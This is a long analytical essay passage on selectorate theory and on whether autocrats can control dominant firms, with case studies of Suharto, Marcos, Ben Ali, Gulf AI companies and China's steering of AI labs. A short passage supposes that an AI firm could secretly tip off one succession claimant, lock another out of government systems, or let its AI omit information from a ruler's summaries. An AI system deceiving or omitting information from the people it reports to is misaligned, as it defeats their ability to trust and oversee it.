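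The formula suggests one way this could work. Suppose a ruler needs 20 supporters and has only 40 people to choose from, mostly generals and party officials. Each has a *q* of 0.5 and costs $9.1 million. If 40 newly rich AI entrepreneurs join that pool, *q* falls to 0.25 and the price of each supporter falls to $6.5 million. The old elite becomes cheaper even if he dismisses none of them, because they know he could replace them.

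Newcomers strengthen a ruler only if he can replace them too. Forty entrepreneurs who each depend on him for licences and contracts would strengthen him, but one dominant firm could demand more from him than any general could. He therefore has a reason to keep the AI industry divided, even if a single large firm would build better models.

The old elite may also be strong enough to resist. In his book *The Road to Repression*, Kaire found that about half of all autocracies became more repressive after opening their economies, which he attributes to the strength of their elites. Party and military leaders feared that new business groups would dilute their influence, and a ruler who ignored them risked a coup. Mexico's presidents, for example, reassured their party's elite by cracking down on opponents they had long tolerated. In a country like that, an AI firm would have to win over the party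 or the army as well as the president, and the president might have to restrict the firm to keep their support.

### How well the theory fits the evidence

The 2003 book's statistics seemed to show that governments with larger winning coalitions provided more public goods. But coalition size has a correlation of about 0.8 with democracy, so its effects are hard to separate from those of free elections and civil liberties. To try to separate them, the book replaced each country's democracy score with the part of the score that coalition size did not predict.

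Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that this was a mistake. It attributed to coalition size everything that the two variables had in common, exactly as if the book had left democracy out. When they restored the actual democracy scores and the other variables the book had treated the same way, 33 of the 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed. The faulty method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. For instance, the book had claimed that people live nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, which Clarke and Stone found to be more than four times too high.

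The theory's inventors accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) found that coalition size had the predicted effect, with statistical significance, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. In *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, Gallagher and Hanson (2013) remained sceptical because the measures were so rough. In the original data, coalition size could take only five values and selectorate size only three. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since built a new measure from V-Dem data and compared it with eight common indicators of regime type in *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022).

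Most of this dispute is about whether large coalitions produce public goods. How much the firm can demand from the ruler depends instead on the theory's claim that supporters stay loyal because they fear exclusion. The book's data cannot test that claim separately, because *W*/*S* and *W* have a correlation of 0.99.

Gallagher and Hanson also object that the theory gives all supporters the same preferences, so only their number matters. China and Vietnam grew fast and greatly reduced poverty under narrow elites, as did South Korea and Taiwan before they became democracies. The theory predicts instead that communist countries should all resemble North Korea, with a small elite that does little for anyone else. Gallagher and Hanson conclude that a coalition's composition is at least as important as its size. A V-Dem policy brief on a 2025 paper by Knutsen and colleagues similarly reports that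 the diversity of a regime's supporters affects how long the regime lasts.

An irreplaceable firm is an extreme case of this objection, since it differs from every other supporter. The firm's preferences could matter, as well as how much the ruler must give it for its support. An AI company probably wants a reliable electricity grid and good universities, which would benefit many other people, but it may also want to sell the ruler surveillance. Selectorate theory is poorly suited to that combination because, as Gallagher and Hanson point out, it groups political freedom and economic services as public goods, so a ruler in the theory cannot provide more of one and less of the other.

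The 2015 article *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* calls the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. One reason is that many dictatorships have no working rules for choosing the next leader, so it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate. The *q* of 0.05 in the example is therefore an assumption, and nobody could calculate the true figure for a real dictator's supporters. Share prices, like those of the companies linked to Suharto, may give a rough estimate.

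## How do dominant firms fare under personal rulers?

Coalition theory predicts that a supporter can demand a great deal if every possible ruler would need them, but little if they owe everything to one ruler. Indonesia under Suharto, the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos and Tunisia under Zine El Abidine Ben Ali all had businesses that dominated important industries. Because all three rulers eventually fell, these cases show how much of that power belonged to the businesses themselves.

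### Suharto and the Salim group

General Suharto forced President Sukarno to hand over power in 1966 and ruled Indonesia until May 1998. His most important businessman was Liem Sioe Liong, who had arrived from China without money in 1938 and later supplied Suharto's soldiers. Borsuk and Chng (2017), in *A Javanese “King” and His Cukong*, call Liem Suharto's main *cukong*, a Chinese financial backer protected by a powerful politician or officer. Liem's Salim group became Indonesia's largest conglomerate.

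Flour milling shows how the protection worked. In the early 1970s, Liem's company Bogasari set up mills in Jakarta and Surabaya to grind wheat that the United States sent as aid. According to *Suharto's business empire*, an article in the activist newspaper Green Left, the state logistics agency confined a Singaporean competitor to eastern Indonesia by decree and gave Bogasari the west, where people ate 80% of the flour.

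In return, Liem sent money to Suharto's relatives, senior generals, foundations and political machine, Golkar. He took Suharto's cousin as a business partner and gave two of Suharto's children shares in his bank, Bank Central Asia. Before elections, Suharto would summon the Chinese Indonesian tycoons to his ranch and ask for donations, and Liem decided how much each should pay. One scholar whom Borsuk and Chng cite thought that money from outside the budget came to perhaps half of actual government spending in the regime's early years.

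Suharto therefore needed businessmen but could do without any particular one. He also got money from the state oil company and from other tycoons, some of whom had at first been closer to him than Liem. He saw his advisers one at a time and played them off against each other. Liem's son Anthony, who often went to these meetings, said that the family was "just only one of the players" and that Suharto "made his own decisions". Liem took on tasks for the president even when they lost money, and there is no comparable record of Suharto giving way to Liem.

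Liem's background also made it safe for Suharto to enrich him. Inside Indonesia's *What happened to the Suharto-era tycoons?* argues that Suharto created an economy in which a Chinese minority had economic power but could not threaten him politically. As an immigrant from a minority that many Indonesians resented, Liem could hardly have run for president or rallied people to protest.

### What Suharto's health was worth to investors

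Well-connected companies may make high profits because their owners are good at business, so profits alone don't show how much the connections are worth. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), Raymond Fisman therefore studied how share prices moved when investors heard that President Suharto was ill. Such a rumour wouldn't change an owner's talent, but it could mean that his connection to the president would soon be worthless.

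To rank the companies, Fisman used ratings from the Castle Group, a consulting firm in Jakarta. Its consultants had rated the 25 largest business groups from 1 (least) to 5 (most) on how much they thought each group's profits depended on political connections. The groups belonging to Suharto's children scored 5, as did Liem's, while the Bakrie brothers' companies scored 1. Together, the 25 groups had 79 companies on the Jakarta stock exchange.

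Fisman found six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when worrying news about Suharto's health reached the market. On 4 July 1996, for example, the government announced that he was going to Germany for a check-up. Share prices in Jakarta fell by 2.3% that day, according to the blog Bayesian Heresy (2008). For each episode, Fisman estimated how much worse a company's shares did for every extra point on the scale. Multiplying this by four gives the gap between the most and least connected companies.

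| Episode | Extra loss for each point on the scale (percentage points) | Gap between a company rated 5 and one rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January–1 February 1995 | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| 27 April 1995 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| 29 April 1996 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 4–9 July 1996 | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| 26 July 1996 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 1–3 April 1997 | 0.90 | 3.6 |

Connected companies did worse every time, though only the last three results were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The gap was also wider when the news alarmed investors more. Fisman measured their alarm by how far the whole Jakarta market fell, after allowing for movements in other Asian markets. When he pooled the episodes, he got

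*d* = 0.19 + 0.28*m*

where *d* is the extra loss for each point on the scale, in percentage points, and *m* is the market's fall in per cent.

These rumours only made Suharto's departure more likely, so the falls they caused reflect only part of what the connections were worth. To estimate the whole value, Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would fall if Suharto suddenly died. Their most common answer was 20%. Putting 20 into the formula gives an extra loss of about 5.8 points for each step, so the most connected companies would have lost about 23 percentage points more than the least connected. The claim that connections made up nearly a quarter of a favoured company's value comes from this estimate, which relies on the bankers' guess and on a formula that Fisman had fitted to much smaller falls.

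The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Connected companies might have been more sensitive to bad news in general, so Fisman checked how they fared at other bad times for the market. He found no link between connections and losses in the week after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, or after large falls in American shares.

Suharto's actual departure is not a clear test of what connections to him were worth. His children's companies lost much of their value in early 1998, but Fisman found no systematic relationship between connections and share prices in those months. The currency had collapsed, there were riots, and few shares were trading. Suharto's successor, B. J. Habibie, was also his ally, so investors may have expected some of the old arrangements to continue.

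Fisman's method could also help identify an AI firm that any ruler would need. If the firm earned much of its income from one government and its shares hardly moved when the ruler fell ill, investors presumably expected the next ruler to keep paying it.

### Marcos and the Lopez family

The Lopez family in the Philippines looked much less replaceable than Liem. Eugenio Lopez controlled Meralco, which supplied Manila's electricity, the broadcaster ABS-CBN and the newspaper *Manila Chronicle*. His brother Fernando was vice-president. According to an account on ABS-CBN's own news site, Eugenio backed Ferdinand Marcos in 1964, after Marcos's predecessor had tried to close the family's companies. Marcos won the presidency the next year. The Philippine Star's *Lopezes didn't get back Meralco on silver platter* (2002), an opinion column, describes Eugenio as a kingmaker whom Marcos resented having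 to court.

Marcos declared martial law in September 1972 and abolished the vice-presidency. Soldiers closed ABS-CBN and the *Chronicle* and occupied Meralco. According to a column in The Philippine Star (2020), Marcos's brother-in-law, Kokoy Romualdez, then pressed Eugenio to hand over all the family's businesses for very little. Eugenio hesitated, and in November the government jailed his son Geny, accusing him of plotting to kill Marcos.

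But Marcos's defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, said that Eugenio came to him in 1973 and asked the government to take over both ABS-CBN and Meralco, according to Manila Bulletin (2020). Two letters from February and March 1973 offer to sell Meralco. The family says Marcos's men prepared the documents and made Eugenio sign while they held his son hostage, according to The Philippine Star's *Meralco was sold to Marcos under duress, says Pimentel* (2002). The dates support the family's account, since Geny had been in prison for about three months when his father signed the first letter. The family gave up Meralco, but Marcos still didn't free Geny, who escaped in 1977.

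Marcos could keep Manila's electricity running without the Lopez family, who owned the power company. He needed only the power stations, the cables and the staff, most of whom had no reason to leave because the owner had changed. The family's television channel and newspaper could not help it once soldiers occupied the buildings. Before 1972, when Marcos had to share power with Congress, the Lopezes had come close to what Kang calls capture by business, but martial law ended that within days.

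Marcos distributed the spoils among people who depended on him. Romualdez and the businessman Roberto Benedicto competed for ABS-CBN, and Benedicto got it, according to *Blatant distortion of history*, an opinion article in the Philippine Daily Inquirer. Benedicto also ran the government's sugar commission, whose trading arm became the only legal buyer and exporter of sugar, so planters had to accept its price.

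The coconut industry went to another friend, Eduardo Cojuangco. From 1973 the government collected a levy from coconut farmers. Part of the money paid for a bank, which Cojuangco headed, and the bank helped him bring most of the country's coconut mills under one company. The farmers' levy had therefore helped fund a monopoly that could set the price of their crop. Like Liem, both men had taken over industries by decree, and Marcos could have given the monopolies to somebody else with another decree.

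### Ben Ali's family and its licences

After Tunisia's 2011 revolution, the authorities confiscated the businesses of Ben Ali's family and gave economists the records. The seizures covered 114 people and property worth about $13 billion, more than a quarter of Tunisia's annual GDP. *All in the Family* (Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora, 2014) matched 220 of the confiscated firms with the national business register and tax data. These firms produced about 3% of private output but made 21% of net private profits.

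The economists thought that entry rules explained much of the difference. Tunisia's investment code required a government permit to operate in some industries, such as telecommunications and air transport. Foreigners also needed approval from a commission, chaired by the prime minister, to own more than half of a company in some industries. From 2005 the commission handled only two or three applications a year and approved about half.

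Ben Ali could change these rules himself. The World Bank's *All in the Family, State Capture in Tunisia* (2014) reports that he signed 25 decrees introducing new permit requirements in 45 industries, limits on foreign investment in 28 and tax advantages in 23. It also finds that new restrictions were more likely in industries where his family already had firms, and that the family started firms in industries as restrictions came in.

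In a later revision covering 662 confiscated firms, most of them tiny, Rijkers and colleagues compared industries with both kinds of restriction to the other industries under the investment code.

| Family firms' share of | Industries with both restrictions | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Jobs | 10.5% | 1% |
| Output | 42.6% | 1.2% |
| Net profits | 54.5% | 3.3% |

The president's relatives were thus fairly minor businesspeople outside the protected industries. Even inside those industries, a few companies made most of the money. The ten largest family firms earned about 10% of the country's gross private profits.

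The revised paper puts the family's share of net private profits at 16% instead of 21%. Net profits subtract other firms' losses from the total, which raises the share of any profitable group. Among firms that made a profit, the family's share was about 11%. The revised paper also makes more cautious claims about causes. The family may have picked industries that were already lucrative and restricted, or its members may have been better at dealing with officials.

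One case suggests Ben Ali's family could use the rules against a competitor. His wife, Leila, founded the International School of Carthage. Despite public protests, the education minister later closed a respected private school, regarded as its direct competitor, for breaking registration rules. This anecdote doesn't show whether Ben Ali or his wife's relatives took the lead. The relatives may have had a lot of influence over him, but they needed his signature for their privileges, whereas he could have governed without their airline or cement company.

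### What outlasted the rulers

Many of the cronies kept or recovered their wealth. Liem fled to Singapore in May 1998 after mobs attacked his house and businesses (Indonesia at Melbourne). His bank failed, and the group pledged more than 105 companies to the government to settle its debts. Several ministers and other politicians wanted to dismantle or confiscate the group, according to The Jakarta Post (2014), but Anthony Salim kept Indofood, which made flour and noodles. He used its profits to buy back most of what the family had lost. Demand for noodles did not depend on who was president, but no later president gave the Salims the position they held under Suharto.

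In the Philippines, Cojuangco fled with Marcos in 1986, and the new government dismantled the coconut and sugar monopolies. Benedicto gave up much of his property in a settlement with the government. The Lopezes regained control of ABS-CBN and a large stake in Meralco, though fact-checkers at Vera Files reject the claim that President Corazon Aquino returned their property for free.

Cojuangco came closest to keeping his power after his patron fell. He returned in 1989, came third in the 1992 presidential election, and in 1998 again became chairman of San Miguel, the country's largest food and drink company. The Supreme Court later let him keep one block of San Miguel shares but gave the government another, which had been bought with coconut levy money. He was still rich and influential, but he had to compete with other powerful people for votes and in court, and he never regained the right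 to control an entire crop.

The Ben Ali family lost its companies, but the rules that had protected them from competition mostly stayed. The World Bank warned in 2014 that other businesses could use the same rules and would resist reform. A licence created for a president's AI company could likewise outlast the president and the company's owners, and make the next favoured company rich.

None of these businesses withstood informal rule, but all were replaceable, since others could run a flour mill, a coconut bank or a telephone company. The cases are good evidence of what happens to a firm that dominates its market because a ruler allows it to. They are weaker evidence about a firm whose researchers could leave the country and whose systems nobody else could maintain.

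### Abu Dhabi's AI companies

G42, one of the most ambitious AI companies outside the United States and China, is based in the United Arab Emirates, where Abu Dhabi's ruling family holds most of the power. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and a brother of the president. He also chairs MGX, an investment company that G42 and the state investor Mubadala founded in 2024. G42's shareholders include Mubadala, Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake. State control is plainer in Saudi Arabia, where the state's Public Investment Fund owns 51% of the AI company HUMAIN and the state oil company Aramco owns the rest, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *PIF and Aramco Complete HUMAIN Deal to Expand Saudi Arabia's AI Capabilities*.

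G42 could hardly capture Abu Dhabi's government the way the Guptas captured parts of South Africa's, because the president's brother runs the company. The ruling family had therefore largely absorbed G42 from the start. If the brothers disagreed about the company, that would be a family dispute, and the president could appoint someone else to run it.

The government is vulnerable abroad because G42 depends on advanced American chips, and the US government decides whether it may have them. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов*, a Russian article that relays American reporting, says G42 is believed to have agreed to give up all its dealings with China in return for access. In July 2026, after the UAE helped the United States in its war with Iran, Washington let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence. To keep this permission, they must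 become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

The rule doesn't define becoming an American company, which could mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a clause and did not know whether to take it seriously. The clause may simply give Washington something to bargain with. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its present status than to restructure the companies.

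If G42 became American-owned, its owners could appeal to Washington if the ruler tried to seize it, and he might lose the chips if he succeeded. Even now, a ruler who took G42 from its foreign shareholders would risk losing them. But American ownership would also make the company answerable to the American government. Investigators with a warrant could demand its data, so G42 could no longer credibly offer to let governments keep sensitive work under their own control.

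Abu Dhabi has some leverage over Washington in return. MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Microsoft and Silver Lake also have reason to lobby for G42 to get chips. MGX has dealt with a company linked to President Trump's family, and the July rule provides for a favourable review of MGX's own chip applications. All this gives Washington reasons to be generous, but MGX's shares give it no known control over the AI companies. No Gulf investor owns 5% of Anthropic, the level at which the holding would have to be disclosed.

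OpenAI may become harder for Abu Dhabi to replace than G42. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements covering the government, the state oil company ADNOC and Mubadala, as Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) reports. One project turns regulations into a form AI systems can use to help officials assess permit applications, starting with food imports. Officials still make the final decisions, and the computing takes place in the UAE. But the models are American, and the ruler cannot dismiss OpenAI's chief executive as he could G42's.

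### If the ruler is ill or cut off

A firm's best opportunity might come when a ruler is too ill to govern or has no agreed successor. In the past, people with formal offices and armed men have usually decided the outcome. In 1987 Tunisia's prime minister, Ben Ali, a former interior minister, had doctors declare the elderly president, Habib Bourguiba, unfit to govern, and took his place. In Indonesia, Suharto appointed his friend Bob Hasan, who ran the timber cartel, to his last cabinet in March 1998, and it fell within ten weeks. Neither Hasan's money nor that of the tycoon Liem Sioe Liong could save Suharto once his ministers and the leaders of parliament had abandoned him.

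In Russia in 1999, a businessman came closer to helping settle the succession. Boris Yeltsin was in poor health and nearing the end of his last term. That autumn, a television channel under Boris Berezovsky's influence attacked the main rivals of Yeltsin's chosen successor, Vladimir Putin. The effect of these attacks is hard to judge because the war in Chechnya was also making Putin popular. Like Eugenio Lopez, Berezovsky helped a president into office and then had no power over him.

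An AI firm might keep its influence after a succession struggle, because the winner would need its systems every day. But this also gives the firm less reason to take sides. Suppose it earns $50 million a year from the government and two generals have an equal chance of taking power. If both would keep it on the same terms, it gains nothing by helping either, though it could ask both for more money. If only the first general would keep it, raising his chances from 50% to 70% would be worth $10 million a year. The firm most likely to intervene is therefore one that the government depends on today but a new ruler would replace, such as a company owned by the dying ruler's family.

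A dominant AI firm could quietly intervene in a succession. If it ran the palace's messages and records, it might learn of the ruler's illness before his generals did, and could tell one claimant first. It could also lock the other claimant out of the government's systems for a few days, which might be long enough for its favored claimant to take power.

A healthy ruler could be vulnerable too if he relied on one AI system for his information. Suharto heard from generals, economists and businessmen separately, and they often disagreed. If one company's AI had summarised all their reports for him, he might not have noticed when it left something out.

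## Would a single-party state absorb an AI firm?

Suharto, Marcos and Ben Ali each controlled his favourite businesses personally, so that control ended when he fell. A disciplined ruling party can keep supervising companies when its leaders change. China is the most important example because the ruling Chinese Communist Party is strong and the country has more leading AI companies than any other except the United States. Most of these companies are private, but the party has many ways to direct a firm it doesn't own.

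### How the party steers private firms

The party works partly through its own members. Its constitution requires them to form a branch wherever three or more work together, and over 92% of the 500 largest private companies have party units, according to Asia Times. Among private firms of all sizes, MacroPolo (2020) put the share below half. Most branches do little more than organise study sessions and social events. Lin and Milhaupt's *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2019) argues that the party's informal control is still fairly extensive, because large firms of every kind succeed through party connections and state-created rents. Stanford SCCEI's *CCP Influence over China’s Corporate Governance* reports that when the party asked state-owned companies to write its role into their charters, some private companies did so unasked. They may have wanted to please the party.

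Small shareholdings with special rights, known as golden shares, give officials more definite powers. In January 2023 a fund set up by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) reports that the aim was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video service and web browser. The subsidiary also appointed a director with the same name as a mid-level CAC official. At ByteDance, which owns TikTok, the state-nominated director can chair a "content safety committee", according to a student brief from GW Law. In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang says that such stakes have also come with vetoes over important decisions.

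Since August 2023, AI companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering the public a chatbot. The rules also require them to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies were to test each model on questions it should refuse to answer and show that it refused at least 95% of them. These rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so a lab can develop a model before the censors see it.

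Officials can also use data rules against a company. The ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York in June 2021, reportedly after the CAC had suggested that it wait. Within days the CAC opened a security review and stopped Didi from taking new customers. Didi later paid a fine of 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and left the New York exchange. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every firm to hand over information the authorities consider necessary for national security, according to CSIS's *Can Chinese Firms Be Truly Private*. Companies that cooperate can hope for government contracts, data and computing power.

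In 2026 the government also tightened its control over AI companies' staff. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* cites unnamed people who say leading AI professionals at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval to travel abroad. State companies have long held their senior executives' passports, but travel limits were unusual at private firms.

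The founders of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as web research, tried to get beyond the Chinese government's reach by moving their headquarters to Singapore and then selling the company to Meta for $2 billion. In March 2026 the authorities stopped two of them from leaving China. In April the state planning agency ordered both sides to undo the completed sale, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The Decoder says the core team had moved to Singapore, but IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* says the developers were still in Beijing and Wuhan. By September the founders were running Manus independently again, although it was unclear who would own it, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

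### Ant, Alibaba and Jack Ma

The Chinese state had already acted quickly against Jack Ma's companies. Ma had founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled its financial affiliate, Ant Group, whose payment app, Alipay, had about a billion users. In autumn 2020 Ant was about to sell shares worth more than $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October Ma told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to start. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping had made the decision himself.

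Regulators had a serious reason to worry about Ant. It had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan ($250 billion) of consumer credit, but only about 2% of its lending was on its own books, so banks and other investors carried most of the risk. On the day they summoned Ma, regulators published draft rules requiring online lenders to provide at least 30% of any loan made jointly with a bank. But the securities regulator had approved the share sale only two weeks earlier, after Ant's prospectus had disclosed how it lent. Ma's speech probably affected when regulators acted.

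Ma then dropped out of public view for nearly three months. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), equal to 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for making merchants sell only on its site. The central bank told Ant to become a financial holding company under the bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control, cutting his share of the votes from over 50% to about 6%. A company owned by the city of Hangzhou took 10% of Ant's consumer lending business. In July regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan, and the campaign was largely over.

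By October 2022 Alibaba's shares had lost about four-fifths of their value, though the pandemic and a weak economy also contributed. By early 2023 the government had begun to repair relations with private technology companies, and the CAC's fund bought its golden share in Alibaba's subsidiary at that time. In February 2025 Xi invited leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting in Beijing. A law to promote private business took effect that May.

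Ma kept his freedom and much of his fortune, unlike Mikhail Khodorkovsky in Russia, and Ant's engineers kept Alipay running. But the state overruled Ant on the share sale, the lending business and control of the company. On those matters, it had absorbed the firm without nationalising it. Ant had less leverage than a dominant AI firm would, because customers could switch to Tencent's WeChat Pay.

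### Police contracts and facial recognition

The party has also helped AI firms grow, and the firms have helped it stay in power. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied this relationship in facial recognition, which Chinese police use to identify people on camera. They collected 9,267 cases of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, nearly three million government contracts, and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

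When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, the local police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists repeated the calculation using only the differences in unrest that local weather could help explain. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

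To find out whether the technology reduced unrest, they compared how places with more and less police AI responded to weather that usually makes protests more likely. In one version of their results,

effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23*A*

where *A* is how far a prefecture's past police purchases of AI were above average, in standard deviations. If *A* rises from 0 to 1, the effect falls from 0.92 to 0.69, or by a quarter. Where police had also bought many cameras, the reduction was more than half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and state banks made no clear difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing rather than from better local government in general. But in two of the four versions, the main result was significant only at the 10% level, and police had not chosen at random where to buy AI.

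The companies benefited too. Beraja and colleagues looked at firms whose first government contract came from police in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products (a 49% increase), including some for ordinary businesses. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts brought money and may have given the firms data that no private customer had. Companies without government contracts did not seem to suffer, so the winners were probably not just taking business from them.

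The regime and the firms therefore strengthened each other, but that doesn't show who would win a dispute. Only 1,095 of the 7,837 companies had a police contract, so a police force that needed facial recognition could replace a supplier that refused an order. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a regime's continuing demand for AI might make its promises not to expropriate AI firms more credible. If so, a firm with no rivals would have even less reason to fear expropriation.

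### Why Beijing might not need to seize a firm

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in 2026, argues that China is more likely to steer its AI companies than to seize them. The government wants good models and widespread use of AI in the economy, and it needs talented engineers to achieve both. These engineers want high pay, freedom to experiment and contact with researchers elsewhere. A state takeover could drive the best of them away and leave the rest answering to bureaucrats. It would also add little control, because the government can already direct companies through licences, contracts and computing power.

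On this view, state-owned companies will build more of the computing centres, and ministries will set standards and buy services, but the labs will remain formally independent. The article calls this structure an "exoskeleton" and warns that it could become too heavy. It also argues that the United States is moving towards soft nationalisation by a different route.

The article lists five conditions that could lead Beijing to take harder measures:

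1. A lab becomes indispensable and resists the state's guidance.
2. A model causes a serious security or political incident.
3. There is a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan.
4. An American or allied lab makes a dangerous advance while China still depends on private firms with different interests.
5. The state loses control of computing power, perhaps because labs use data centres abroad.

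Even then, according to the article, the government would begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access and direct orders. But a dominant AI firm would be indispensable by definition, so the first condition would be met as soon as the firm resisted. The argument for steering is therefore strongest for China's current firms, which all have competitors.

The travel restrictions complicate the article's argument about talent. The Straits Times notes that they may discourage ambitious engineers from joining Chinese companies, or persuade them to emigrate earlier in their careers. The government evidently thought losing secrets and staff was worse. The restrictions also make taking over a firm less risky for the state, because the most valuable researchers can't easily move to California if they dislike their new managers, though they could still work slowly.

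### DeepSeek's new shareholders

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap, capable models alarmed American investors in early 2025, shows how steering works in practice. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it from his own hedge fund until June 2026, when it first took money from outsiders. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion yuan from Liang. Private investors such as Tencent had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year ban on selling. Only the state's AI investment fund could invest directly and vote, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026). The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not independently verify these terms.

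The fund paid only about 1 billion yuan, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026). That would buy roughly 0.25% of the company at its new valuation. Liang still has about 84% of the voting control, so the fund can't outvote him. Public reports don't say whether the fund's shares carry a veto, as some golden shares do.

CIW thinks Liang raised the money mainly to keep his staff, since shares in a company with a known value are more attractive to employees. Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent had all hired people from DeepSeek, which hurt Liang but not the government, because all three companies are Chinese. Likewise, the government would lose little if researchers left DeepSeek for other Chinese companies after a takeover.

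By October DeepSeek was raising about 100 billion yuan more, twice its original target, and preparing for a possible share sale in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. A share sale would need regulators' approval, which they could withdraw as late as they did with Ant. Foreign money may be harder to get because Beijing now requires approval for American investment in Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, according to IBTimes UK.

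Chips are a better test of who decides, because the government and DeepSeek seem to have wanted different things. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training failed, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and tried to use Huawei's to run the finished model. But DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, and the two companies have since worked together on programming tools for them, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). DeepSeek appears to be slowly moving toward what the government wanted as Huawei's hardware improves.

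### Officials who trade favours

All this assumes that Chinese officials do what the party's leaders want. Many have taken money to do otherwise, especially in local government. In *China's Crony Capitalism* (2016), the political scientist Minxin Pei examined 260 corruption cases in which several people had colluded. He argues that reforms from the 1990s gave local officials control of land, mines and state companies without making it clear who owned them. Officials could then sell these assets cheaply to friends and relatives. They also sold government posts, and the buyers had to recover the cost, so a single network could take over much of a local administration.

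Yuen Yuen Ang, in *China's Gilded Age* (2020), distinguishes two kinds of bribery. Speed money gets an ordinary permit sooner, whereas access money buys valuable privileges from powerful officials. She thinks access money became the main form of corruption in China, and compares it to steroids, which produce fast growth with dangerous side effects. Local leaders helped businesses both to win promotion by making the economy grow and to enrich themselves. Ji Jianye, for example, rebuilt much of Nanjing as its mayor while taking bribes from businessmen, and in 2015 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

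Pei believes this collusion is rotting the party from within, while Ang stresses that it existed alongside rapid growth and that the leadership restrained more destructive kinds of corruption. Both rely heavily on cases the party chose to expose. Officials with strong protectors may never appear in the records, so nobody knows how many businesses have kept their influence.

An AI firm could begin in the same way. In the facial-recognition study, most buyers were local governments too. A city might give the firm cheap land, computing power and police data, and its leaders might take shares in return through their relatives. When those leaders were promoted to Beijing, the firm would have allies in the central government.

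Anbang began in 2004 as a small car insurer in Ningbo and grew into a national company with the help of political connections. Its chairman, Wu Xiaohui, had married a granddaughter of former leader Deng Xiaoping. By 2017 Anbang had about 2 trillion yuan in assets and owned the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York. The police detained Wu that June. The government took over the company in February 2018, and a court sentenced him to 18 years for fraud and embezzlement. Strategic industries are also vulnerable to such crackdowns. In 2022 investigators detained several managers of the state's main chip investment fund, along with Zhao Weiguo, the former head of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company the fund had supported.

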